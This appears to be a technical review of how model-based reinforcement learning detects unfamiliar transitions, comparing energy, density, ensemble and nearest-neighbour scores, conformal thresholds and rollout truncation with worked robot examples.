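|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, usual outcome | −2.30 | −4.61 | 0 | −6.91 |
| Straight on, slip | −2.30 | −0.01 | −3.00 | −5.31 |

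The left turn is the more unusual transition when measured by the total. A perfect transition model would give the left turn the highest possible score and flag the slip instead.

An image classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, but not the probability of the image. A transition model likewise doesn't learn the probability of its inputs, which include the action the planner chooses. The planner can therefore choose actions that almost never appear in the log without changing the model's confidence in its predictions.

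A separate network that scores state-action pairs can supply the missing state and action terms together. *Enhancing OOD Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Energy-Based Policy Optimization* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier to label these pairs as in or out of distribution, then subtracts the classifier's energy from the reward so that the policy avoids pairs with high energy. Energy is an odd choice here because it sums over both classes. Logits of 8 for "in" and 0 for "out" give an energy of about −8, and so do logits of 0 for "in" and 8 for "out". The difference between the two logits would distinguish these cases.

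Cao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks. Their method also stores and reuses the best past experiences, which may account for some of the improvement. Task performance is also only indirect evidence about the score.

### Energies from different queries

An energy-based transition model assigns one number, E(s, a, s′), to a state, action and next state together. If it is a conditional model, it turns energies into probabilities separately for each query:

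p(s′ | s, a) = exp(−E(s, a, s′)) / Z(s, a), where Z(s, a) = ∫ exp(−E(s, a, u)) du

Adding any function b(s, a) to the energy multiplies both the numerator and Z(s, a) by exp(−b(s, a)). The factor cancels, so every next state keeps its probability. Similarly, a classifier's probabilities don't change when the same function of the image is added to every logit. Here the query (s, a) takes the place of the image.

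For example, suppose each query has two possible next states. Their energies are 1 and 3 at one query, and 6 and 8 at another. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. But a detector that rejects energies above 5 accepts both next states at the first query and rejects both at the second, including the one with probability 0.88.

Energy differences between next states are still meaningful within a query, because b(s, a) cancels. A gap of 2 makes one next state about 7.4 times as likely as the other. A detector can therefore compare possible outcomes of one action, but it can compare the energies of two different actions only if there is reason to believe that b is similar for both.

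Training may not make the energy depend on whether a query is familiar. Contrastive methods lower the energy of the logged next state and raise the energies of alternatives. If the alternatives belong to the same query, any offset b(s, a) appears in every energy and cancels from the loss. Computing E(s, a, s′) + log Z(s, a) removes b, but the result is −log p(s′ | s, a), which measures only how surprising the outcome is, not how unfamiliar the query is. A joint model normalises once over all triples, so b(s, a) can't be added freely because it would change the probability of the query itself.

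A single threshold can still work in practice. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preprint, uses one for all queries to cut off unreliable rollouts. On held-out data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, energy and prediction error had a correlation of 0.79, so any variation in b was evidently too small to hide the relationship there. However, the test set mixed ordinary samples with noise-injected ones, and two well-separated groups can produce a high correlation even if energy and error are only weakly related within each group. Random noise is also a cruder test than a planner that searches for favourable errors.

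### Does a large variance mean familiar or unfamiliar?

Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, use energy to decide when an agent trained on one task, the teacher, should advise another agent on a related task. They score the teacher's policy, not a transition model. The teacher gives advice only in states that its score marks as familiar. For discrete actions, they use the ordinary energy of the policy's logits. For a policy that outputs a Gaussian over D action coordinates, they derive the score

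φ(s) = Σ_i log σ_i(s)

and treat a larger value as more familiar. The derivation starts from the quadratic energy E(s, a) = Σ_i (a_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²). Integrating exp(−E) over all actions gives (2π)^(D/2) times the product of the σ_i, and the logarithm of this is φ(s) plus a constant.

The same formula for a transition model contradicts the self-score derived earlier. The density at the mean is highest when the predicted distribution is narrow, so a small variance indicates familiarity under the self-score, while a large variance does under the energy score. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the log of the top probability equals the energy plus the top logit. With a quadratic energy, the equivalent of the top logit is always zero, so the two scores are the same number with opposite interpretations. The quadratic energy is also not the only valid choice, and adding a suitable b(s, a) to it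 would give every query the same energy score without changing any probability.

The argument for Deng and colleagues' sign must therefore come from how the policy learns. Their policies start with σ_i = 1. Early in training, the mean is often far from the good actions, so updates widen the distribution. Frequently visited states receive more of these updates, and where many actions work, the distribution stays wide. Deng and colleagues weight each sampled action by how well it worked. They prove that an update increases φ(s) if these weights are non-negative and the weighted variance of the actions is at least σ_i² in every coordinate and larger in at least one.

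The condition may not last. In their derivation, the change in log σ_i² is proportional to

(v_i + (ā_i − μ_i)²) / σ_i² − 1

where ā_i and v_i are the weighted mean and variance of the sampled actions. Suppose σ_i = 1 and the good actions have a variance of 0.25 around a point 2 units from the policy's mean. The expression equals 3.25, so the distribution widens. If the mean then moves to that point before σ_i has changed much, the expression becomes about −0.75 and the distribution narrows. More training in a familiar state can therefore lower its score.

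Deng and colleagues tested the score on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to open a window and the student also had to learn to close it. The other used two ways of pressing a button. In both experiments, each with three training runs, states from the new task scored lower than those from the teacher's own task, as expected, and clustered near φ = −2.8. But that is the lowest possible score, because Deng and colleagues set a minimum of 0.5 for each of the four σ_i, and 4 log 0.5 = −2.77. Familiar states scored lower in the button task, which requires precise movements, than in the window task. A task that needed even more precision might push familiar states down to the same minimum. Deng and colleagues also warn that the link between energy and visits may weaken when the policy learns from data collected by a different policy. Such data are common in training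 sets for transition models.

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed log, usually penalises a large variance. Cao and colleagues explain why. Let U(s, a) be the difference between the expected value of the next state under the model and under the true dynamics. The model's overestimate of a policy's return is the discounted sum of these differences along a rollout. If each reward includes a penalty u(s, a) of at least the discounted size of U(s, a), the estimated return does not exceed the true return. Many methods use ensemble disagreement for u, and some use the variance that the networks predict.

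Disagreement is a reasonable proxy for the model error U because it often grows where data are sparse. Predicted variance is a weaker proxy. If the model has learned the correct spread of outcomes on the wet patch, its predictions match the true dynamics and U is zero, however large σ_i is. A penalty on σ_i would still steer the robot away from the patch, even if it has crossed it a thousand times. A narrow but wrong prediction on carpet would receive almost no penalty.

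Whether a transition model's predicted variance is higher or lower on novel queries depends on the environment and on how the network extrapolates. In a nearly deterministic simulator, σ_i becomes very small on logged queries, so if it stays larger elsewhere, a large variance is a useful warning of novelty. If the logged transitions are noisy and the network predicts a small σ_i outside the log, a large variance indicates a familiar query. Both can happen in different parts of one environment, so the direction found on a few novel queries may not hold for the rest.

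### The feedback loop, and correct predictions without support

Even a good density score would leave two problems that classifier tests rarely cover. One is that a transition model's test points come partly from the model itself, because each output in a rollout becomes part of the next query, whereas a classifier's images come from outside. *Biased Dreams* (2026) uses this to produce unfamiliar queries in a latent world model, keeping a sequence of actions fixed while the predicted states drift until states and actions no longer match. For the corridor robot, a left turn meant for the corner might come when the predicted position is still halfway along the wall, which is an unfamiliar combination of a familiar position and a familiar turn.

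The study then takes the states with the highest ensemble disagreement as its out-of-distribution cases. This leaves out states where all the networks agree on a wrong prediction, so the sample can't be used to measure how often such errors occur.

Wen and colleagues ran 48 rollouts of forty random actions each on a simulated walking robot. The predicted states drifted until they were twice as far from their neighbours as any state in the agent's experience was from its own, but the unmodified model's uncertainty estimate hardly changed.

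A score for one step can also miss errors inherited from earlier steps. Suppose steps 3 and 4 of an eight-step rollout are doubtful and the others look normal. Scored on its own, step 5 is accepted even though it starts from a state that the doubtful steps produced. Wen and colleagues instead convert each step's doubt into a trust value and multiply these values along the rollout. With a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4, the product falls to 0.61 and then 0.37, and stays there.

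In one test, removing the least trusted fifth of predicted steps reduced the average error of the rest by 32%, compared with 19% when steps were ranked by single-step uncertainty. Much of this reduction comes from depth, since later steps usually have larger errors. On three tasks, removing the deepest steps worked about as well as removing the least trusted ones. Among steps at the same depth, removing the least trusted ones still reduced error on all three tasks, by up to 23%.

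The other problem is that an unsupported prediction may still be correct. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) explicitly assumes that a noticeable prediction error coincides with an observation unfamiliar to the policy. This assumption can fail in both directions, because the corridor robot's model can be right at the unfamiliar speed of 0.6 metres per second and wrong at the familiar wall. *OOD-RL-Bench* similarly warns that autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with little error.

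The preprint presents the correlation of 0.79 on HalfCheetah as evidence that energy detects out-of-distribution data, but this result has the same ambiguity because it relates energy to prediction error. An engineer deciding where to collect more data needs to know which queries lack support, whereas a planner needs an estimate of a prediction's likely error to decide whether to rely on it. A detector that rejects every unsupported query would also reject the accurate prediction at 0.6 metres per second.

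## Which scores can be trained on transitions themselves?

A score trained on logged transitions can supply the state and action terms that a transition model leaves out. Whether it does so depends on the training loss.

### Energies over whole transitions

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a second network on the same trajectories as the transition model and used it to keep a planner away from unfamiliar transitions. The second network is a denoising autoencoder. Training adds random noise to a logged transition x = (s, a, s′) to produce y, and the network g learns to recover x. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best possible network is

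g(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

where p is the density of the noisy transitions and the gradient points in the direction in which log p rises fastest. The network therefore moves unusual transitions towards more common ones. The planner pays a penalty proportional to ‖g(x) − x‖², the squared size of this correction.

The penalty depends on the slope of the log-density, not its value. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of corridor runs at 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second and none in between. At 0.5, the two groups' contributions to the slope cancel, so the penalty is zero in the middle of the gap.

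To get a score that measures height, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, trained an energy network E(s, a, s′) instead. They minimise

‖x − y + σ² ∇E(y)‖²

which fits the slope of the energy to the correction that removes the noise. The planner then maximises the predicted reward minus α E(s, a, s′), summed over the steps of the rollout.

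This loss uses the energy's gradient with respect to the state, the action and the next state. Adding a non-constant function b(s, a) to the energy would change that gradient and therefore the loss, so the loss leaves only a constant shared by all transitions undetermined. The energy is therefore a score for the whole transition, including the query. However, if two groups of logged transitions are so far apart that noisy samples almost never fall between them, the loss hardly determines the difference in energy between the groups.

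The energy network is also separate from the transition model, so it can help detect the model's bad predictions. If the transition model predicts that the robot ends up inside a wall, the energy can be high because no logged transition ends there.

On HalfCheetah, with an ensemble of transition models trained for 300 episodes, the planner's average return was 10,955 without a penalty, 12,967 with the denoising penalty and 13,052 with the energy penalty. The standard deviations were around 3,000, so the difference between the two penalties is negligible, despite the denoising error's flaw. Neither penalty helped on three tasks with few action dimensions. Training the energy network also takes more compute, because each update has to differentiate through a gradient.

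*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) applies a related idea to DINO-WM, a world model for images. A second model learns to reconstruct latent states from the same dataset, and the planner penalizes predicted states that this model reconstructs badly. The score depends only on the predicted state, so it would miss an impossible jump between two ordinary states.

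### Energy-based transition models

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the transition model with a conditional energy model in *Offline Transition Modeling via Contrastive Energy Learning*. The energy model predicts the next state by searching for one with low energy.

They train the network with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Each logged transition comes with 15 wrong next states, called negatives, and the network learns to pick out the real one:

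loss = −log [exp(−E(s, a, s′)) / Σ_j exp(−E(s, a, s′_j))]

The sum runs over all 16 candidates. If their energies are equal, the loss is log 16, or 2.77. If the real next state's energy is 5 lower than that of every negative, the loss is 0.10.

The negatives come from Langevin dynamics, which starts from a rough guess and repeats the step

s′ ← s′ − (ε²/2) ∇E(s, a, s′) + εz

where the gradient is with respect to s′ and z is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step moves downhill in energy, with some randomness. After 50 steps, the negatives tend to be where the model wrongly gives low energy, and the loss raises the energy there. Prediction uses the same descent, usually with less noise. An extra penalty discourages energy slopes steeper than 5 in the direction of s′, which would disrupt the descent.

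The main advantage of an energy model is that it can predict abrupt changes. In one test, an agent jumps from a track that has a springboard between positions 0.65 and 0.75. With a force of 0.74, it reaches a height of 2.9 from the springboard and 0 from anywhere else. Near the springboard's edges, a network that outputs the height directly tends to predict heights in between, which never occur. An energy function can have one minimum at 0 and another at 2.9, and the model predicts whichever height has the lower energy. The prediction can therefore jump at the edge even though the energy changes gradually with position. Chen and colleagues' energy model followed the jump more closely than an ordinary forward model, which also predicted some negative heights.

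Chen and colleagues also compared the forward and energy models' errors on held-out data from 20 simulated-robot datasets. They write that the forward model had the smaller error on 16 of them, but their table shows the energy model ahead on 16. When they trained on one dataset and tested on others from the same robot, the forward model's errors were clearly larger. They also used rollouts to estimate the returns of new policies. For policies on a hopping robot, with medium-quality training data, the average error fell from 303 to 47.

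These tests measure prediction rather than detection. When Chen and colleagues trained policies, they penalised the spread between the predictions of five energy models instead of using the energy to flag out-of-distribution transitions. They reported an average score of 82.0 on 12 D4RL tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports an average of 35.3 from a rerun with the official code and settings. The policy results are therefore in doubt, though the rerun did not cover the springboard test. Prediction also takes about five times as long as with a forward model.

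### Harder negatives and an energy cut-off

The same preprint, from February 2026, does use energy as a detector. Its method, MC-ETM, changes how the negatives are made. In a space with many dimensions, Langevin dynamics that starts from random noise often produces implausible states, such as a leg bent at an impossible angle. The network can reject these without learning much about what the action does. MC-ETM tries to produce states that look ordinary but do not follow from the query:

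1. An autoencoder, trained beforehand on the logged next states, compresses s′ into a vector z. This has 5 numbers for the hopping robot and 10 for the other two robots.
2. Gaussian noise changes z to z̃ = z + σε.
3. Langevin dynamics searches near z̃ for a vector with low energy. It uses the energy of the decoded state plus ‖z − z̃‖² / (2σ²), which keeps the search close to z̃.
4. The decoder turns the result into a full state, and a second Langevin search refines it.
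5. The 20 negatives enter the contrastive loss together with the real next state.

Prediction also starts in the latent space and finishes in the state space. If the final energy exceeds a threshold δ, the method stops the rollout and assigns a value of zero to the future beyond that step. Zero is pessimistic only if the future rewards would have been positive, a problem MOReL avoids by using a large negative reward.

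Below the threshold, MC-ETM applies a second safeguard using five energy models. Each model samples ten next states, and MC-ETM estimates the future reward from each state and averages the estimates for each model. It then lowers the action's value in proportion to the standard deviation of the five averages. The penalty can therefore be larger for predictions a centimetre apart on either side of a stair edge than for predictions a metre apart on open floor, where the values may be similar.

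The 0.79 correlation between energy and prediction error discussed earlier comes from a test with noise-injected samples. The preprint does not specify whether the noise went into the state, the action or the next state. Noise in the recorded next state would raise the measured error even for an accurate prediction.

MC-ETM scored an average of 80.8 on the 12 D4RL tasks, while MOBILE, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 80.0. Parts of MC-ETM were also removed one at a time on three medium-quality datasets.

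| Robot | Full method | Without latent negatives | Without energy cut-off | Without ensemble penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the energy cut-off reduced the score by about 7 points on average, while removing the ensemble penalty reduced it by 29, so the ensemble penalty contributed much more on these tasks.

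MC-ETM usually predicted more accurately than the alternatives, but it sometimes did worse far from the training data. After training on random Walker2d behaviour, it had an error of 2.01 on the medium-expert dataset, compared with 1.17 for a standard energy model and 1.69 for an ordinary network.

The preprint also proves a bound on how much return the learned policy can lose relative to the best policy. One term in the bound is 2R / (1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy enters the cut-off region, where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a probability of 10%, this term is 20, while the largest possible return is 100. The bound assumes that the ensemble penalty covers the model's error wherever the energy is low, so it does not account for silent errors.

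Each energy model takes five to seven hours to train, and prediction is five to six times slower than with an ordinary network. The researchers consider this acceptable because generating rollouts takes only about 10% of the time spent on policy training.

### What the contrastive loss leaves free

Both methods draw their negatives from the same query, so the free term b(s, a) cancels from the loss. The slope penalty does not constrain b(s, a) either, because both methods penalize only the slope in s′, which b(s, a) does not affect.

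This matters because MC-ETM treats a query as out of distribution if its lowest energy over all next states is above δ. From the formula for a conditional energy model,

min E(s, a, s′) = −log [max p(s′ | s, a)] − log Z(s, a)

where both the minimum and the maximum are over s′. The first term on the right is low when the outcome is predictable and high when it is random. The second contains the free term. Neither measures how often the query appears in the log.

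The score may still work because of how training changes the energies. A gradient step applied directly to the energies lowers the real next state's energy by as much as it raises the negatives' energies in total. Training therefore creates a valley at each logged query without changing the candidates' average energy. An unfamiliar query may have no comparable valley, so the descent ends at a higher energy. But one threshold can separate familiar from unfamiliar queries only if the average energy is similar across queries, and the loss does not require that.

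MC-ETM uses a δ tuned separately for each dataset, with values from −10 to +5. For Walker2d, δ is −5 on the medium dataset and +5 on medium-replay. These differences show that an energy of zero has no fixed meaning. However, b(s, a) could still be constant within each model, since separately trained models can have different constants.

A detector could subtract the average energy of several alternative next states for the same query. This would cancel the free term and leave a measure of the valley's depth. But a familiar query with a random outcome could also have a shallow valley, so the score could still fail to distinguish randomness from novelty.

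### Densities over state-action pairs

Another approach scores the query without using the next state at all. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, use a Morse network, which converts a state-action pair into a vector f(s, a) and compares it with a fixed target m:

M(s, a) = exp(−λ ‖f(s, a) − m‖²)

The score M is 1 at the target and approaches 0 far from it. One part of the loss, the average of −log M over logged pairs, raises the score of logged actions. The other part, the average of M over logged states combined with random actions, lowers the score of random actions.

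If the network could choose each score freely, the minimum of this loss would be

M(s, a) = min(1, p(a | s) / u)

where u is the probability of the action under a uniform random choice. The frequency of the state multiplies both parts of the loss and cancels. At the junction in the earlier example, the robot turned left in 1% of cases and drove straight in 99%. With four possible actions, u is 0.25, so the left turn scores 0.04 and driving straight scores 1. In the unexplored room next door, there are no logged states, so the loss doesn't determine the score of any action.

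The Morse network measures whether an action is usual in a known state, not whether the state is known. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt acknowledge that it extrapolates poorly to unseen states, so they stop a rollout when the product of its scores falls below 0.95. If every step scores 0.99, the product is 0.951 after five steps and 0.941 after six, so the rollout ends at the sixth. This can catch gradual drift caused by slightly unusual actions. It is less reliable if a prediction error takes the rollout into an unseen state, because the scores there come from the same network.

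The score may be of little use on logs of random behaviour, because the logged actions and the random negatives then have the same distribution and the formula gives an ideal score of 1 for every action. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt also use log M as a penalty that lowers the estimated values of unusual actions. Removing this penalty reduced the total return over 12 tasks by 12.5%, but returns rose by 8% and 14% on two of the three random datasets. Both increases were within about one standard deviation, so they only weakly support the explanation.

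The method has a fixed scale, so Srinivasan and Knottenbelt could use one threshold for all 12 simulated walking and running datasets. They also used a single transition model instead of an ensemble. Their results were the best, or within one standard deviation of the best, on nine of the datasets. Training took about 25% longer than with MBPO, the ensemble method that many of these algorithms build on.

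### Flow-matching scores

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into data. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* describes the usual procedure, which draws a noise sample ε and a data point x and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t) ε + t x

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and the network v learns to predict the velocity x − ε from x_t and t. Following the learned velocities forwards turns noise into data. A detector can follow them backwards to turn a data point into a noise value, then use that value to judge how typical the point is.

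*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), a preprint, lists flow-matching scores among the common ways to judge whether a latent state-action pair has support. A simple version would use the flow to map data to noise and measure how far the result is from zero. If the training data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an ideal flow maps a value of 0.5 to a noise value of 5, which is extremely unlikely.

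Distance alone can fail, however. In the log with equal groups of runs at 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second, symmetry means that an ideal flow turns 0.5 into a noise value of exactly 0. The middle of the gap then looks like the most typical speed. The full density also accounts for how much the flow stretches space:

log p(x) = log p_noise(x₀) − ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt

where x₀ is the noise value and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The flow spreads a small range of noise values across the wide gap, so the integral is large and the density is low. Computing it requires many evaluations of the network for each score, and the divergence is expensive in high dimensions.

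The result also depends on which variables the flow models. A flow over state-action pairs measures how common the query is. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies flows over actions for a given state as the most common type. These flows cannot detect an unfamiliar state. Other flows model the next state for a given query, so they cover only the outcome term.

### Nearest neighbours in latent space

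A nearest-neighbour score needs no training beyond the encoder. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* describes a procedure that encodes the reference data, scales every vector to length 1, and measures each vector's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. With 1,000 reference points and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these distances. The detector must store the reference vectors and search them for each query.

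For transitions, the vector can contain the latent state and action, and optionally the next latent state. The relative scale of these parts matters. Suppose neighbouring latent states are typically 5 units apart, and an action consists of two motor commands between −1 and 1. Two actions can then differ by at most 2.8 units, which would increase a state distance of 5 to √(5² + 2.8²) = 5.7, or by only 15%. A completely new action in a familiar state could therefore go unnoticed.

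Scaling the vector to length 1 can also remove useful information. If the vector contained only the two wheel speeds, driving straight at 0.5 and at 0.6 metres per second would give the same scaled vector, so the detector could not flag the faster speed as new.

### Ensemble disagreement as a reward penalty

Ensemble disagreement is computed from the transition models themselves. A common method, used in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is to train several Gaussian networks independently and keep those that perform best on validation data. If the validation data come from the same log as the training data, this selects for accuracy on queries the log covers, not for useful disagreement elsewhere.

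*MOBODY* (2025) trains seven models and calculates the standard deviation of their predictions for each coordinate of the next state. The largest of these is the uncertainty u(s, a), and the policy learns from the penalised reward

r̃ = r − β u(s, a)

Suppose the seven models predict that the corridor robot will advance 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 metres. The standard deviation is 0.012 metres. If their predicted headings have a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, then u is 0.05. If the headings were in degrees, u would be 2.9, so the coordinates need a common scale.

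Even then, the right penalty weight can vary widely. Chen and colleagues used a similar penalty with their energy models and chose weights from 0.5 for one HalfCheetah dataset to 15 for two Hopper datasets. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt give this need for tuning as a reason to avoid ensemble scores.

Researchers often call this a MOPO-style penalty, after an algorithm that trains an ensemble on the log, generates short rollouts with penalised rewards and trains a policy on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typically based on disagreement, but *MOPO* (2020) used the largest standard deviation that any network predicted for the next state. This standard deviation is meant to represent randomness.

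In MOPO's comparison, the two penalties gave similar returns on D4RL. Predicted standard deviation did better on tasks the paper classed as out of distribution, and both were much better than no penalty. This fits the earlier point that a large predicted variance can be a useful warning in nearly deterministic simulators. However, the comparison measured returns, not how well either score detected errors.

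Disagreement can rise for both unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions, but it does not estimate the density of either.

### Which terms each score measures

The table compares the scores using the three parts of log p(s, a, s′). Before the agent acts, any score that needs s′ has to use a predicted next state.

| Score | State, log p(s) | Action, log p(a \| s) | Outcome, log p(s′ \| s, a) | Main cost |
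|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error on (s, a, s′) | Slope only | Slope only | Slope only | One extra network |
| Joint energy on (s, a, s′) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training through a gradient |
| Reconstruction error on the predicted state | No | No | No, only whether s′ looks familiar | One extra network |
| Contrastive energy on (s, a, s′) | No | No | Yes, apart from the free term b(s, a) | About five times slower prediction |
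| Morse network on (s, a) | No | Yes, in logged states | No | One extra network |
| Flow density on (s, a) | Yes | Yes | No | Many network evaluations per score |
| Flow density on s′ given (s, a) | No | No | Yes | Many network evaluations per score |
| Nearest neighbours on (s, a) | Yes | Yes, if suitably scaled | No | Storing and searching the log |
| Nearest neighbours on (s, a, s′) | Only in the total | Only in the total | Only in the total | Storing and searching the log |
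| Ensemble disagreement | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | Several transition models |

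## How is an alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

None of these scores comes with a natural alarm level. MC-ETM's energy cut-off, for example, needed separate tuning for each dataset. Conformal calibration sets the level from held-out normal data alone, without any examples of anomalies. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* gives the usual rule for a score that is higher when a query is less familiar:

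1. Choose the share α of normal cases that the detector should accept.
2. Compute the scores of n normal cases that played no part in training.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)α⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and raise an alarm for any higher score.

With n = 99 and α = 0.9, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If nothing distinguishes a new normal case from the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The detector accepts it if it takes one of the first 90, so the probability of acceptance is 90%, or more if there are ties. With only eight calibration cases, the rank is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the detector accepts everything.

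The guarantee holds for any score, however poor. A detector that used a random number as its score would still accept 90% of normal cases, but also 90% of bad predictions. The score alone determines how many bad predictions a detector catches, and predictions with large errors can still score below a calibrated threshold.

The 90% is also an average over all normal cases, so a detector could reject every left turn at the junction where the robot turned left 1% of the time and still meet the target. The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well. With 99 calibration cases, the acceptance rate of any one threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

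### Why a new policy breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that conformal methods lose their usual guarantee when the data drift over time, because drift violates the assumption.

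A new policy can break exchangeability even if the model and the dynamics stay the same. If the log contains mostly slow driving and a new planner tends to choose high speeds, the planner will query the model on fast actions more often than they appear in the calibration data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a threshold as valid only for the policy it was calibrated under, so it adds a safety margin before using the threshold with the next policy.

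In the preprint *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how far coverage can fall when the actions change. They kept a released world model fixed and used 192 one-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real Franka robot arm. Their score was the model's prediction error, so the threshold was an error bound that should cover 90% of transitions. They drew calibration cases mainly from small arm movements and test cases mainly from large ones, where the errors tended to be larger. As they increased this contrast, coverage fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%.

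The remedy is to weight each calibration case by how much more often the new policy produces it:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

Here d(s) is how often a policy visits a state, and π(a | s) is how often it chooses an action there. The threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the calibration scores, with the new query's weight assigned to an infinitely high score. With exact weights, coverage under the strongest shift returned to 91.0%. It reached 90.9% with weights from a classifier trained to tell old queries from new ones. Training this classifier does not require the outcomes of the new queries.

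Reweighting reduces the effective number of calibration cases. Suppose the log contains 10 left turns and 990 straight drives at the junction, and the new policy turns left half the time. Each left turn has a weight of 50 and each straight drive about 0.5. By the usual measure of effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 40 equally weighted ones. In Mittal and Gupta's test, the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73. Capping the weights at 5 limits this loss but reduced coverage to 83.8%.

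If the log contains no left turns, π_old is zero for that action and reweighting cannot help, so the method cannot calibrate a detector for novel actions. Mittal and Gupta did not face this problem because they drew their calibration and test cases from the same 192 transitions.

Another option is to keep the planner close to the calibration data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a bound on the prediction error and also restricts planning to an ellipsoid fitted to the calibration latent states. This restriction rules out distant states, but the planner can still visit states inside the ellipsoid in different proportions from the calibration data. A threshold can also adapt to observed errors, as in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), but only after the real next states arrive.

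### How false alarms add up

If steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per step produces at least one false alarm in about 92% of 50-step episodes, since the probability of no alarm is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To reduce this to 5% of episodes, the rate per step would have to be about one in a thousand, and the conformal rule would need about 975 calibration cases to set such a threshold.

Steps are not independent in practice. Consecutive states are similar, so false alarms often come in runs and may affect fewer episodes than independent ones would, but the average is still 2.5 false alarms per 50-step episode.

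A better approach is to calibrate on whole episodes, for example by recording the highest score from each of 99 normal episodes and using the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new normal episode then has at least a 95% chance of raising no alarm. This guarantee requires the episodes to be exchangeable, but steps within an episode may depend on each other. The approach gives a higher threshold, so the detector misses more anomalies.

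*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses a threshold that changes during the episode. At each moment, it allows a margin around the average normal score. It sets the margin's width using each calibration episode's largest deviation from that average. This suits tasks where some stages, such as gripping an object, normally score higher than others.

### Cutting the rollout

The simplest response to an alarm in an imagined rollout is to stop the rollout, as MOReL and MC-ETM do when they train a policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, preprint, September 2026) does this while training the transition model itself. The model learns from multi-step rollouts, and early in training the later steps are so inaccurate that they waste computing time and can degrade the training signal.

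The model has five output heads on one shared recurrent network, and the variance between the heads' predictions measures uncertainty. After 60 warm-up iterations, each batch of rollouts stops when its average variance reaches a threshold, with a minimum length of 4 steps and a maximum of 32. The threshold is set at the end of the warm-up to the typical variance at the second predicted step. As the model improves, the variance takes more steps to reach the threshold, so the rollouts get longer.

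Zymla and colleagues tested the method on data from ANYmal-D, a simulated four-legged robot. Errors are in standard deviations of the state variables.

| Rollout length in training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps needed to match the first row's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 after warm-up | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
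| Stopped at the threshold | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive method's threshold is a heuristic with no guaranteed acceptance rate. The method needed 72% fewer rollout steps than training with 32 steps throughout, and it had the lowest error on long forecasts. When Zymla and colleagues replayed the rollout lengths from each adaptive run without using uncertainty, accuracy was the same to within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. The uncertainty estimate was useful because it found a good schedule automatically, but the experiment gives little evidence that it identified individual unreliable rollouts.

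### Lowering the reward

A reward penalty lets the rollout continue but lowers the reward for doubtful steps. It needs a weight instead of a threshold. When Zymla and colleagues trained policies inside their model, a larger weight reduced both the predicted task reward and the gap between the return predicted by the model and the return in the simulator.

Wen and colleagues, whose Lucid Dreaming method gives each predicted step a trust value, change how much the agent learns from imagined rewards. Many agents train with a critic, a network that estimates the future reward from a state. At each step, the training target combines the critic's estimate with the rest of the imagined rollout. Lucid Dreaming makes the proportions depend on trust:

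R_t = r_t + γ [(1 − λτ) v(s_{t+1}) + λτ R_{t+1}]

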